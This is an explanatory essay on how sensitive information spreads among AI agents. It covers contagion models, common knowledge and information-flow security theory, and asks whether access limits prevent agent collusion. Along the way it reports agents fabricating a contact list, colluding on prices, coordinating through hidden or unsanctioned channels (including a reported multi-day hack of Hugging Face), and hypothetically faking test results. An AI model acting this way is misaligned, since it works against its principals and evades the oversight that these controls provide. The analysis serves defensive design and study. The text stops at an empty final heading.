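# How sensitive information spreads among AI agents, and whether access limits can prevent collusion

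## What AI agents share, and what counts as collusion

An AI agent is an AI model, currently a large language model, that runs in a loop: it plans a step towards a task, acts through software tools, observes the outcome and starts again. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop to distinguish an agent from a model that only answers a prompt. Most agents also have some memory that outlasts a single step. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it is supposed to act for.

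Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers, sort documents and arrange travel, and they can run many copies of one design. Each running copy is a separate agent with its own context, which is the text the model works from when it produces its next step. Copies of the same model share everything they learned in training, but if one copy then reads a password, the others don't have it until something passes it to them.

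### How information gets from one agent to another

Anything that one agent can change and another can observe will serve as a channel. The most familiar channel is the direct message. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a written request to a booking agent but leaves out the departure city, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class fare from the wrong airport. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems built from several language-model agents, finds that such agents still communicate mainly through explicit messages, partly because people can inspect and control them.

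Shared memory is a store that several agents read from and write to, and that outlasts a single exchange. For example, a sales agent might update a file of customer notes on Monday, and a support agent might open it on Thursday. Some designs rely entirely on such a store. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system in which agents have no direct contact and no memories of their own, and post everything to a public "blackboard" that all of them can read. Shared stores save agents from repeating one another's work, but the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) notes that simple versions lack any control over which role may read what. A secret written to a store without these controls is available to every agent that uses it.

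Agents also leave traces in the tools they share. Suppose two employees each have an assistant agent with access to the office calendar. One assistant books the meeting room for Thursday afternoon, and the other sees the booking and picks Friday, although neither has sent a message. Biologists call this indirect communication stigmergy, and the standard example is an ant laying a scent trail that other ants follow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as the equivalents among language-model agents. The line between a trace and a shared memory is blurry, since a shared document can be either. But people set up a memory to store information, whereas a trace is a by-product of work, so an administrator listing channels is more likely to leave out the trace.

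### Arrival, uptake and joint action

A case from mid-2025 shows why it is useful to distinguish three things that discussions of "spread" often treat as one. Reid and colleagues describe the case, which took place in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies have their own computers but share a chat and file system. Four agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real, and the group spent four days searching for the list.

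The file's name first had to arrive in an agent's context. The agent then had to take it up, that is, rely on it in later steps. Several agents acted on it together only after that. None of these steps guarantees the next. For example, humans in the same episode repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist. This correction reached the agents just as the false belief had, but they did not take it up.

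Reach is the share of all agents that end up holding a piece of information. If three agents in a group of a hundred know a password at the start and ninety know it at the end, reach is 90%. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of those ninety rely on the password in their work and a fifth of that half use it in a joint plan. Then nine agents in a hundred take part in the plan (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09). A study that measured only reach would report 90%, which a reader could mistake for the rate of collusion. The calculation is only a sketch, because joint action needs at least two agents whose actions fit together, but it shows how far reach can exceed participation in a joint plan.

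Research on agent memory runs into the same difficulty. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attack that plants an instruction in an agent's memory for use in a later session. The experimenters measured the planting and the later use separately, so the rate at which planted instructions take effect is not the success rate of the whole attack. How much agents rely on what they have stored can also depend on its wording. In another test Lin and colleagues describe, agents stored a user's claim in notes that sometimes sounded more certain than the user had been, and the agents relied on the claim less when the experimenters edited the notes.

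A transcript of agents planning to collude is not enough to show that they acted on the plan. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used *Colosseum*, an experimental framework for auditing groups of agents, and report what they call "collusion on paper", in which agents agree in text to work against the group's task but often do not act on that agreement.

Matching behaviour also does not prove that information passed between the agents while they ran. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that two agents' decisions can be correlated because of a common cause. Two copies of one model with the same instructions may make the same choice. So if agents still act alike after an experimenter cuts every known channel, that does not prove there is a hidden one.

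### Leakage, coordination and collusion

Leakage occurs when information reaches an agent or person not authorised to have it. Reid and colleagues use the narrower term "context leakage" for cases where data an agent handles for one principal appears in another principal's context. They attribute this partly to training, since developers train most language models to talk with a single user, and such models do not reliably track who may know what. Leakage can happen without collusion, as when an agent pastes one customer's complaint into another customer's thread.

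Coordination is broader than collusion and mostly welcome. Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another, whether or not anyone objects. *AgentsNet* (2025), a test of teamwork among language-model agents, includes a colouring task in which each agent in a network must choose a different colour from its neighbours. An agent can message only its neighbours and must answer after a fixed number of rounds. The agents coordinate without colluding, because they share information and fit their choices together as the task's designers intend.

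There is some dispute about what else is needed for sharing to count as collusion, and Hammond and colleagues note that no universal definition exists. The word usually means secretive cooperation between two or more parties at someone else's expense, and in the classic cases the cooperation also breaks a law or rule. Intent and illegality are hard to apply to AI, because it is unclear what intent would mean for a simple trading program, and existing law may not cover what such programs do. Hammond and colleagues therefore define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, a test based on the interests of the people affected rather than the agents' state of mind.

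Nakamura and colleagues make the idea measurable for teams that have one common task. Let F be the score that the team is supposed to maximise. Let x\* be the choices that all the agents make in normal operation, and x′ the choices that result when a coalition of at least two agents deviates and the rest carry on as before. The coalition is collusive to degree Δ if

F(x\*) − F(x′) ≥ Δ, with Δ greater than zero.

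The inequality holds when the coalition's choices lower the team's score by at least Δ points. An auditor can apply it without guessing at motives, but cannot use it alone to distinguish collusion from incompetence, because two agents that blunder also lower the score. Nakamura and colleagues also measure whether the coalition gains, and have a language model judge the agents' conversations.

A team score doesn't help when the agents work for rival principals. If the pricing agents of several shops all keep prices high, each shop may be pleased while customers pay more. To cover both settings, collusion can be defined as coordination that benefits the agents or their assigned goals and either goes against a principal's wishes or harms third parties. The term describes a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like intentions.

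Collusion is tacit when agents reach it by watching one another's actions, without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues sketch how this could happen in an online marketplace. Each seller's agent finds that rivals match every price cut, so cutting gains nothing, and that they often follow price rises. Prices then settle well above the competitive level. Collusion is explicit when agents communicate about it, either openly or through messages with hidden meanings. Hammond and colleagues warn that this distinction may not hold for AI systems, whose communication can take forms very unlike human speech.

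### Ways to limit access

A designer can limit the spread of sensitive information by giving each agent only the data its task requires. This reduces the number of initially informed agents, which are those that hold a piece of information before any exchange takes place. Reid and colleagues describe a stricter variant in which the agents work with placeholders, so they never hold real customer names and cannot pass them on. Separate software inserts the names at the end, after checking permissions. This kind of limit does not cover information that agents discover or produce as they work.

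A designer can instead restrict which agents can communicate with each other, a pattern called the group's topology. Ten agents in a chain have nine links, and losing any one of them splits the group. In a star, everything passes through the agent in the middle. Ten agents that can all talk to each other have forty-five links, and cutting one has little effect. These counts are accurate only if the designer has listed every channel, and a shared calendar can connect two agents that the diagram shows as separate. New channels can also appear while the system runs, for example when an agent opens a URL sent by an outsider and reaches a service that its principal does not control.

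Filtering keeps the links between agents but limits what they can send. In an insurance office, the agent that sorts claims might have to send a form with fixed fields for the claim number, date and amount instead of a free paragraph. Other filters scan outgoing text for names or account numbers, or reword each message before delivery to try to destroy any hidden code. Reid and colleagues rate scanning as useful but limited, because an agent can disclose the same thing in many different words, and they say that rewording blocks many hidden signals but not all.

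Security engineers distinguish two kinds of rules that can enforce such limits. One is access control, which the US standards agency NIST defines in its glossary entry *access control* as the process of granting or denying specific requests to obtain and use information. Access control rules are attached to the resource, for example by specifying which agents may open the payroll file.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-4 Mappings* describes information-flow control, one of NIST's standard controls, as governing where information can travel rather than who may access it. In its full form, it applies the same rules to every copy and summary of the information, so an agent with access to the payroll file could not put a paraphrase of it into notes that everyone reads.

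### What "deployed" covers

"Deploying" an AI system usually means releasing it to customers. Many AI developers' safety policies follow this usage and concentrate on tests before public release, according to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR objects that models can already be dangerous before they are released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internally deployed AI, predicts that the most advanced systems will be deployed first inside the companies that develop them. "Deployed" therefore has to cover both products that customers use and agents that a laboratory runs internally, including for training or testing.

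Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Coding tools that start several worker agents were an exception. Agents that dealt with customers mostly had narrow jobs, often with only one agent active at a time. Such products offer little opportunity for collusion, so the lack of observed collusion among them is weak evidence that agents would not collude if they had the chance. Much of the evidence on running agents comes from laboratories, which can run hundreds of them at once on similar tasks. It includes the case that made the subject pressing in 2026, in which OpenAI agents under test used an unsanctioned "message board" to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). It is unclear how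 far such findings apply to an insurer's customer-service agent.

This section asks how far sensitive information travels when only a few agents hold it at first, and whether limiting who starts informed, or who can reach whom, keeps agents from colluding. Mathematical models of spread help mainly with the first question, and security theory helps establish what access rules can guarantee. In controlled experiments, researchers track secrets from agent to agent, or add and remove channels to see whether collusion changes. Reports on agents in operation can cover the whole process, from the information's arrival to the agents' joint action, but they usually lack a comparison group to show what would have happened under different limits.

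## What models of spread predict when a few agents start informed

Epidemiologists' simplest model for estimating how many people a disease will eventually infect also works for information, with "informed" in place of "infected". In the model, every agent in a large group is equally likely to contact every other. A few agents start with the information. Each informed agent passes it to randomly chosen agents for a while, then stops.

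### The final-size equation

In this model, the share of agents that the information eventually reaches is the solution z of

z = 1 − (1 − s)·exp(−R·z).

Here s is the share of agents informed at the start, and R is the average number of agents that each informed agent would inform if none of the others had the information yet. The term exp(−R·z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power −R·z. Because z appears on both sides, one solves the equation by guessing a value for z, computing the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating until the value settles.

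Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, explains the equation by working out the share of agents left uninformed, 1 − z. An agent stays uninformed only if it did not start informed and no other agent passes it the information. A share 1 − s did not start informed. The share z that becomes informed makes R attempts each to pass the information on, so an average agent receives R·z attempts. If attempts land at random, the chance of receiving none is exp(−R·z). The share left uninformed is therefore 1 − z = (1 − s)·exp(−R·z).

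Solving the equation for several values of R gives these figures for reach:

| R | 10% start informed | 1% start informed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 4.5% |
| 1.2 | 51% | 35% |
| 2 | 83% | 80% |
| 3 | 95% | 94% |

In a group of 1,000 agents with R = 2, cutting the number initially informed from 100 to 10 lowers the number eventually informed from about 828 to 800. With R = 0.8, the same cut lowers it from about 282 to 45.

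When R is below 1, each wave of newly informed agents is smaller than the one before. With R = 0.8, ten agents inform about eight, those eight inform about six, and the total can't exceed about fifty, so reach depends heavily on how many agents started with the information. When R is above 1, the waves grow until most attempts to share the information reach agents that already have it. The total number of agents informed is then almost the same whether ten or a hundred started with it.

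So limiting who starts informed reduces reach mainly when the channels are already weak. In a system with R = 2 and 10% of agents informed at the start, lowering R to 0.8 leaves reach at 28%, while lowering the initially informed share to 1% leaves it at 80%. Doing both brings reach down to 4.5%.

Britton defines R as the rate at which a carrier makes contacts divided by the rate at which carriers recover, so ending agents' sessions sooner should lower it. Suppose an agent contacts another agent every two hours and loses its context when its session ends after four hours. Then R is 2. Ending sessions after ninety minutes would reduce R to 0.75, as long as the agents have no memory that outlasts the session.

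The equation describes large groups, in which random variation averages out. With only a few initially informed agents, spread can die out early even if R is above 1. For example, if the number of agents that each one informs varies randomly around an average of two (a Poisson distribution), information that starts with one agent dies out about 20% of the time. If it starts with three agents, it dies out less than 1% of the time. *A Law of Large Numbers for SIR on the Stochastic Block Model* (2024), which analyses spread across linked communities, gives the general result that a large outbreak is not certain with a fixed number of initial carriers, but its probability approaches 1 as that number grows. Reducing the number of initially informed agents to one therefore helps even when channels are strong, whereas reducing it from a hundred to ten helps very little. The same paper proves that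 extra carriers never reduce final reach, so in this model informing fewer agents at the start cannot increase it.

### Gossip, shared stores, hubs and bridges

The final-size equation doesn't predict how fast information spreads. Computer scientists study speed using "push" gossip, in which each informed agent passes the information to one randomly chosen agent per round. No agent ever stops, so everyone eventually gets the information. Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser (2020), in *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph*, show that one informed agent needs on average log₂(n) + ln(n) rounds to inform a group of n, plus a small term that barely changes with n. The log₂(n) part comes from the early rounds, when almost every contact reaches an uninformed agent and the informed group nearly doubles each round. The ln(n) part comes from the end, when each remaining agent has about a 37% chance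 of being missed in any round.

For 1,200 agents, roughly the number in the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face hack, the two parts are 10.2 and 7.1, for a total of about 17 rounds. Starting with twelve informed agents instead of one shortens this by three to four rounds. If a round takes a minute, limiting the information to one agent at the start instead of twelve delays full spread by less than four minutes. Blocking occasional messages doesn't slow the spread much either, because, as *Asymptotically Optimal Randomized Rumor Spreading* (2010) points out, random gossip is highly robust to transmission failures.

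When one agent writes an entry to a shared store, every other agent gets it on its next read. If all 1,200 agents read the store every round, one round is enough. Spread is this fast because the uninformed agents do the asking. In a star network where the central agent has the information and calls one of the 1,199 others at random each round, more and more of its calls go to agents it has already told, and it needs about 9,200 rounds to reach them all. If the outer agents call the centre instead, as agents do when they read a shared store, they all have the information after one round. *Quasirandom Rumor Spreading* (2010) reports a similar contrast for networks in which a few members have very many links. Spread can be slow if informed members only push the information out, but if uninformed members also ask for it, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

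Information that stays in a store permanently can also eventually reach every agent. In the final-size equation, R increases with how long carriers keep passing information on. An entry that nobody deletes stays available indefinitely, so R grows without bound, exp(−R·z) shrinks to zero and z rises to 1. If each agent has a 10% chance of opening the store in any given hour, 27% of agents will have seen the entry after three hours, 92% after a day and more than 99% after two days. Deleting the entry after three hours would limit direct readership to 27%, although some of those readers may have copied it elsewhere.

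Removing a hub, such as the central agent of a star network, similarly stops the spread at once, but the agents that already have the information keep it. A bridge is a link between two parts of a network that otherwise have little or no contact. Suppose 1,200 agents form two groups of 600 joined by a single link. Cutting that link caps reach at 50%, however high R is within each group, but only if all the initially informed agents are in the same group. In a divided network, limiting who starts informed can reduce spread more than the final-size equation suggests, because it can keep a whole group uninformed.

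### Why joint action can need more than reach

Agents that have received a proposal to collude may still need reassurance before they act on it. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish simple contagions, which require contact with only one carrier, from complex contagions, which require contact with at least two different carriers. A football score is a simple contagion, since hearing it once is enough. Joining a strike is usually a complex one, because it is risky for the first few to join and a call to strike is more credible and legitimate when it comes from several people.

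Hearing from several sources differs from hearing from the same source several times. If each contact with a carrier succeeds with probability P, the chance that at least one of E contacts succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)^E. When P is 10%, ten messages from one agent have about a 65% chance of success. But if the receiving agent acts only after two different agents have taken part, ten messages from one agent are not enough to make it act.

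A contagion needs more ties to cross from one neighbourhood to another when people join only after several of their contacts have. Centola and Macy calculate the number for people on a ring, where each has ties to the nearest neighbours on both sides. If each person needs *a* active contacts before joining, the contagion needs *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties to cross, which is one for a simple contagion, three if people need two contacts, and six if they need three. In the three-tie case, two ties recruit the first person on the far side, and the third recruits a second person, who also has the first recruit as a neighbour. So a single link between two teams of agents could carry a password across without being enough to recruit the other team into a scheme.

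Relying on this would be risky. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) revises the result for cases where people sometimes join before reaching their threshold. Even with a little of this noise, links between distant parts of a network speed up the contagion. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so agents built on them would probably be noisy in this way.

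Agents may also need to know what the others know. Halpern and Moses (1990) study this for networks of computers in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. They say a computer "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every situation consistent with what the computer has observed. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

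A puzzle about children with muddy foreheads illustrates the idea. Alice and Bob are both muddy, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see, and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both answer no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and when the father asks again, both say yes. Telling each child privately would not have helped, because Alice would not know that Bob had been told and could conclude nothing from his first answer.

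Agents that receive private notes are in the position of the children whom the father took aside. Suppose ten agents each receive a private note suggesting that they all fake a test result, and the plan works only if at least six of them join in. All ten have the suggestion, but no agent can tell from its own note whether any of the others got one. If the note is on a board that all ten are known to read, each agent can infer that the others see it too, and that they can infer the same about everyone else. Halpern and Moses describe the limiting case, in which what computers know is the contents of a memory they all share, so anything that one of them knows is common knowledge. Whether agents can see who else receives a message seems to matter more than the type of channel. A private message that lists all ten recipients creates much of the same shared knowledge as a board that all ten are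 known to read, while a board that few agents are known to check creates much less.

Replies to private notes are of limited help. Halpern and Moses discuss two generals who will win if they attack together but lose if either attacks alone. Their messenger may not get through. The first general needs confirmation that his message arrived, the second needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge, so no finite number of messages can make a simultaneous attack certain.

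Halpern and Moses show that no new fact can become common knowledge in any real system with slight uncertainty about timing. They explain that computers still coordinate all the time because most joint action doesn't have to be exactly simultaneous. It is often enough for everyone to learn a fact within a few seconds of each other, or just eventually, and a reliable broadcast achieves that. They also note that even the generals could use a protocol under which, if one attacks, the other very probably does too. Private notes therefore make joint action riskier for the participants but don't rule it out.

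The whole group doesn't need common knowledge either. Chwe (2000), in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, models people who will take part only if enough others do. He finds that in the smallest networks that let them coordinate, people fall into stages, from initial adopters to late ones. The members of each stage need common knowledge among themselves, but they only need to know about the earlier stages. If agents behave this way, a board that only a small core can read might be enough to start a scheme that others join later.

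Some evidence suggests that people respond to publicity as the theory predicts. In an experiment in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, participants chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and trying for a larger one that they would get only if their partner also tried. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both than when a messenger told both or each found out separately. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, Chwe describes a radio soap opera that seemed to influence villagers only when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or in community meetings. Both cases involve humans, and language-model agents might need more or less reassurance.

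### How well the assumptions fit language-model agents

Real agents do not contact each other at random. For example, a planning agent may message dozens of workers that reply only to the planner. *Dependence Structure and Epidemic Outcomes in Heterogeneous SIR Models* (2026) extends the final-size equation to groups whose members differ both in how easily they catch an infection and in how many contacts they make. Averages are misleading when the same members score high on both. Suppose R would be 0.8 in a uniform group, but a tenth of the agents are four times as receptive as average and four times as active in passing information on, while the rest are at two-thirds of the average on both. The averages are the same as in the uniform group, but the effective R doubles to 1.6. From a tiny start, the information reaches about 25% of the group, where the simple equation predicts almost none.

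Selective interest could easily produce this kind of overlap. An answer key is useful to every agent taking the same test, and those agents are also the most likely to discuss it with one another. Hardly any of them would have a use for a customer's home address. The same system could then have an R well above 1 for the answer key and well below 1 for the address. Limiting who starts informed would in that case protect the address much better than the key.

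Spread also depends on where the first informed agents are in the network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents playing a game that rewards pairs for choosing the same word. The agents' choices followed response patterns taken from four language models. They then added a committed minority that always used a rival word, and measured how large it had to be to overturn the established one. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median size needed was 3% of all agents when the minority occupied the most connected positions, or hubs, 16% when it was placed at random and 35% when it occupied the least connected positions. Because the game rewards matching, it resembles coordination more than leakage. Still, the result suggests that a cap on the number of informed agents could fail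 if the few who are informed are hubs.

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, tested directly whether language models have thresholds. They gave a small model a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim, and measured how likely the model was to adopt the claim. The probability followed an S-shaped curve, low at first and then rising steeply, as in a complex contagion. For a plausible claim, the model needed the support of three peers if they were described as experts, but more than nine if they were described as unreliable. Models instructed to be credulous adopted the claim after one endorsement, while those instructed to be highly sceptical never adopted it.

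When Banerjee and Moghaddas connected 30 such agents, the claim spread to an average of 67% of them in tightly clustered networks and 43% in nearly random ones, which fits Centola and Macy's theory. In another test, they added agents that never gave up the belief, waited until the whole group had adopted it, and then withdrew that pressure. The group kept the belief, which suggests that cutting off the original sources may achieve little once a belief is established. However, the models were small, and accepting a weather forecast is very different from deciding to use a stolen password.

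Cutting links may also reduce R by less than a designer expects. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) finds that network density does not affect the spreading threshold if each agent sends a fixed amount of traffic. An agent that divides ten messages an hour among twenty colleagues can still send ten an hour when it is linked to only five of them, and R falls only once the agent starts repeating itself to colleagues that already have the information. To lower R reliably, a designer would have to limit messages as well as links.

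Finally, agents can lose or change details when they paraphrase. If each retelling leaves an item intact 90% of the time, only about 35% of copies are intact after ten retellings. In the final-size equation, a 10% loss per retelling roughly multiplies R by 0.9, which makes a big difference only when R is close to 1. A shared store avoids the problem because every reader sees the original entry. Distortion protects exact information such as a password better than it protects a plan, because one wrong character makes a password useless, while the gist of a plan can survive a lot of rewording.

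## What security theory says access rules can guarantee

While models of spread estimate how far information is likely to travel, security theorists work out how far it could travel if every agent used its permissions fully, and which rules would stop it even then.

Consider three agents in an accounts office. Agent A may read the payroll and write to a scratchpad. Agent B may read the scratchpad and write to a tool's log, and agent C may read the log. An administrator could record these permissions in an access table:

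| | Payroll | Scratchpad | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | read | write | – |
| B | – | read | write |
| C | – | – | read |

Neither B nor C may open the payroll, yet its contents can reach both. A notes a salary on the scratchpad, B mentions it in the log, and C reads the log:

payroll → A → scratchpad → B → log → C

Sensitive information can spread among agents without any of them breaking an access rule. Denning (1976) points out in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* that most access controls check immediate access to a file and ignore the paths that combined permissions create.

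An auditor can find such paths mechanically. The auditor marks the payroll, then every agent that may read something marked, then everything those agents may write to, and repeats the last two steps until nothing new is marked. Here all three agents end up marked, so reach could be 100% although only one agent has permission to read the payroll. This figure is an upper bound, since A might never write a salary down.

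### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote. The customer has evidence if the program produces faulty output, but usually sees no sign if it leaks the data to the program's owner. Lampson calls the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

Forbidding the program to call any other program would work, but Lampson considers this impractical because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. He proposes a weaker rule, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. By the same logic, an administrator who lets A leave notes for B must also restrict B and whoever reads what B writes.

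A confined program must also keep no memory between calls, because it could otherwise collect a customer's data and hand it over later. Many agents keep this kind of memory.

### Rules that follow the information

Denning's solution assigns a class to every file and agent, and specifies which classes information may flow between. The accounts office could use two classes, "general" and "payroll", and let information flow from general to payroll but not back. An agent may then read a file only if information may flow from the file's class to the agent's, and write to a file only if information may flow from the agent's class to the file's.

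A must be in the payroll class to read the payroll. The scratchpad is in the general class, so A may no longer write to it, and the payroll can't reach B that way. If the administrator moves the scratchpad into the payroll class, B can't read it. If B joins that class too, B can read the scratchpad but can't write to the log. However the administrator classifies the files and agents in between, the payroll can't reach C through them unless C has clearance for it.

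The best-known rules of this kind are the Bell–LaPadula rules, named after the model that Bell and LaPadula began to develop in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). Under these rules, an agent may read only files at or below its own level of secrecy and write only to files at or above that level.

Denning's classes form a lattice, so any two classes have a lowest class above both. Anything computed from two files belongs in that combined class. For example, if a list of names has one class and a list of salaries has another, a list that matches names to salaries belongs in the combined class.

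Labels that change with a file's contents are harder to get right. Suppose A writes a warning on the scratchpad only if somebody earns less than the minimum wage. If the scratchpad is blank, B can infer that nobody does, even though A wrote nothing and the scratchpad's label never changed. Denning shows that several early systems with changing labels missed these flows. Fixed classes avoid the problem here because A can't write to the scratchpad in either case.

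Even if such rules keep the payroll secret, they don't rule out collusion. They let C write to a file that A reads, so C can propose a scheme to A, although A has no permitted way to reply. They also let two agents in the same class discuss anything.

### Noninterference

In 1982 Goguen and Meseguer proposed a definition of security that doesn't mention files or permissions, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One agent is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can affect what the other later observes. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates the definition as a comparison between two runs of the same system. For agent C, it requires that

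output_C(α) = output_C(purge(α)).

Here α is any sequence of actions by the agents, and output_C is what C observes afterwards. The function purge deletes every action by agents that the policy forbids from influencing C.

Suppose the policy forbids A to influence C but lets B do so. A writes in the scratchpad that Lee earns £62,000, B copies the scratchpad into the log, and C reads the salary in the log. If we delete A's action and run the rest again, B copies a blank scratchpad and C sees no salary. What C sees depends on A's action, so the system is insecure. One such sequence of actions is enough to show that a system is insecure, but a proof of security has to cover every possible sequence.

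Rushby also proves that a fixed access table guarantees noninterference if it meets two conditions for every pair of agents X and Y:

- If X can write to something that Y can read, the policy must allow X to influence Y.
- If the policy allows X to influence Y, Y must have permission to read everything that X can read.

The payroll table can't meet both conditions. A writes to the scratchpad and B reads it, so the policy has to allow A to influence B. B would then need permission to read the payroll, which the table doesn't include. The administrator must either give B that permission or remove the scratchpad link between A and B. Rushby shows that the Bell–LaPadula rules satisfy both conditions.

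### The Chinese wall

In a lattice, an agent cleared to read the names and the salaries is also cleared to read the combined list. The administrator cannot let an agent read either list but not both. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a policy that can express such a limit, because what an agent has already read restricts what it may read next. The policy comes from finance, where an analyst with inside information about one company must not advise a competitor.

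Suppose the accounts office handles the payrolls of two rival supermarkets and a bank. A new agent may open any of the three. Once it has opened one supermarket's payroll, it can't open the other's, but it can still open the bank's.

This still lets data leak indirectly. A might read the first supermarket's payroll and copy some of it into the bank's file. B, which works on the second supermarket and the bank, would then see a rival's data. Brewer and Nash therefore let an agent write to one company's files only if it can't read any other company's data, except data disguised to hide which company it concerns. Each company's undisguised data then stays in its own files.

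Under this policy, an office that serves five rivals needs at least five agents. Brewer and Nash also warn against applying the rule separately to each program that a person uses, because the person could then read both rivals' data through different programs. The equivalent mistake with agents would be to treat two copies of an agent as separate readers when they share a memory. One copy could read the first supermarket's payroll and the other the second's, and the shared memory would then hold both.

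### What an administrator can check in advance

As long as the access table stays fixed, the marking procedure finds every path through the listed files. But agents may create files, start helper agents and pass on permissions, all of which change the table while the system runs.

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) represent changes to access rights as commands that edit a table of each user's rights to each file. One command might create a file and record its owner, and another might let the owner give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks when a command enters it in a cell that did not already contain it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no single procedure can determine, for every table and set of commands, whether a particular right could ever leak.

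The proof, outlined in lecture slides from Purdue University, uses an access table to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Rights in the table's cells serve as the machine's memory and commands as its instructions, and the right in question leaks exactly when the machine reaches a certain final state. No general procedure can predict whether an arbitrary machine will reach such a state, so none can predict whether an arbitrary system will leak the right. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, but these concern a restricted case and a variant of the question.

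Harrison and colleagues stress that, despite the theorem, it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe. They give a procedure for checking safety in systems where each command makes only one change to the table, though they concede that such systems aren't very realistic.

Their question is also narrower than the one the payroll example raises. In that example, C never gains the right to open the payroll, so the table is safe by their definition even though the payroll's contents can reach C. An administrator who checked only for leaking rights would approve the table.

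In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder introduced the take-grant model, whose rules for passing on rights are simple enough that the question can be answered in practice. An agent with a "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds, and an agent with a "grant" right can give the other its own rights. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, the time needed to decide whether a take-grant system is secure grows only in proportion to the system's size. A designer could therefore make agents easier to audit by limiting the ways they can share permissions.

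The model also helps show who would have to take part in a leak. If B has a take right over A, B can acquire A's permission to read the payroll without A's help, but if A has a grant right over B instead, A has to grant the permission. Snyder worked out in 1981 how many parties must conspire for a right to pass from one to another. In *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop (1996) gives the number of actors necessary and sufficient to share information and uses it to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft.

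In the payroll example that number is three, because A and B must each read and write, and C must read. If a fourth agent could read the payroll and write directly to the log, that agent and C would be enough.

Agents can "conspire" in this sense without bad intent, since B might routinely copy the scratchpad into the log. Requiring more agents to conspire offers less protection if they are copies of one model. Suppose A and B each pass on a salary one time in ten. The salary reaches the log one time in a hundred if they act independently, but one time in ten if they always make the same choice.

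### Why strict rules need exceptions

Denning's rules classify a result by the data used to calculate it, regardless of how much the result reveals about that data. Suppose the finance director asks C for the company's total wage bill. The total depends on every salary, so it belongs in the payroll class and C can't have it, even though in a large company it reveals almost nothing about any one employee.

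The restrictions can also build up over time. In some of the systems Denning describes, a program's security class rises when it opens more sensitive files and never falls. A long-running agent that opened the payroll once would then have to treat everything it wrote afterwards as payroll information, even if it was unrelated. The Chinese wall has a similar drawback. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, notes that under the original rules an agent can get write access to only one object, and only early in the system's life.

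Most organisations therefore need some declassification, which means deliberately releasing information to a lower class. McLean (1987) argues that a model that never allowed security levels to change would be too restrictive. One option is to let only B release information, so that B receives A's notes and writes only approved totals to the log.

The original definition of noninterference can't describe a system in which A may affect C only through B, because forbidding A to interfere with C also forbids indirect effects. Rushby builds on a revised definition by Haigh and Young. Both definitions check whether C would observe the same thing if A's actions were deleted, but the revised one deletes an action only if B does not act after it. This lets A influence C through B but not directly. Rushby treats what B should let through as a separate problem.

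That decision can be difficult even for totals. If the wage bill is £500,000 before Lee joins and £562,000 afterwards, anyone who sees both figures can work out Lee's salary, though each figure might look harmless on its own. The reviewer has to consider what C already knows and may receive later, and access tables don't contain that information.

### Assumptions that language-model agents strain

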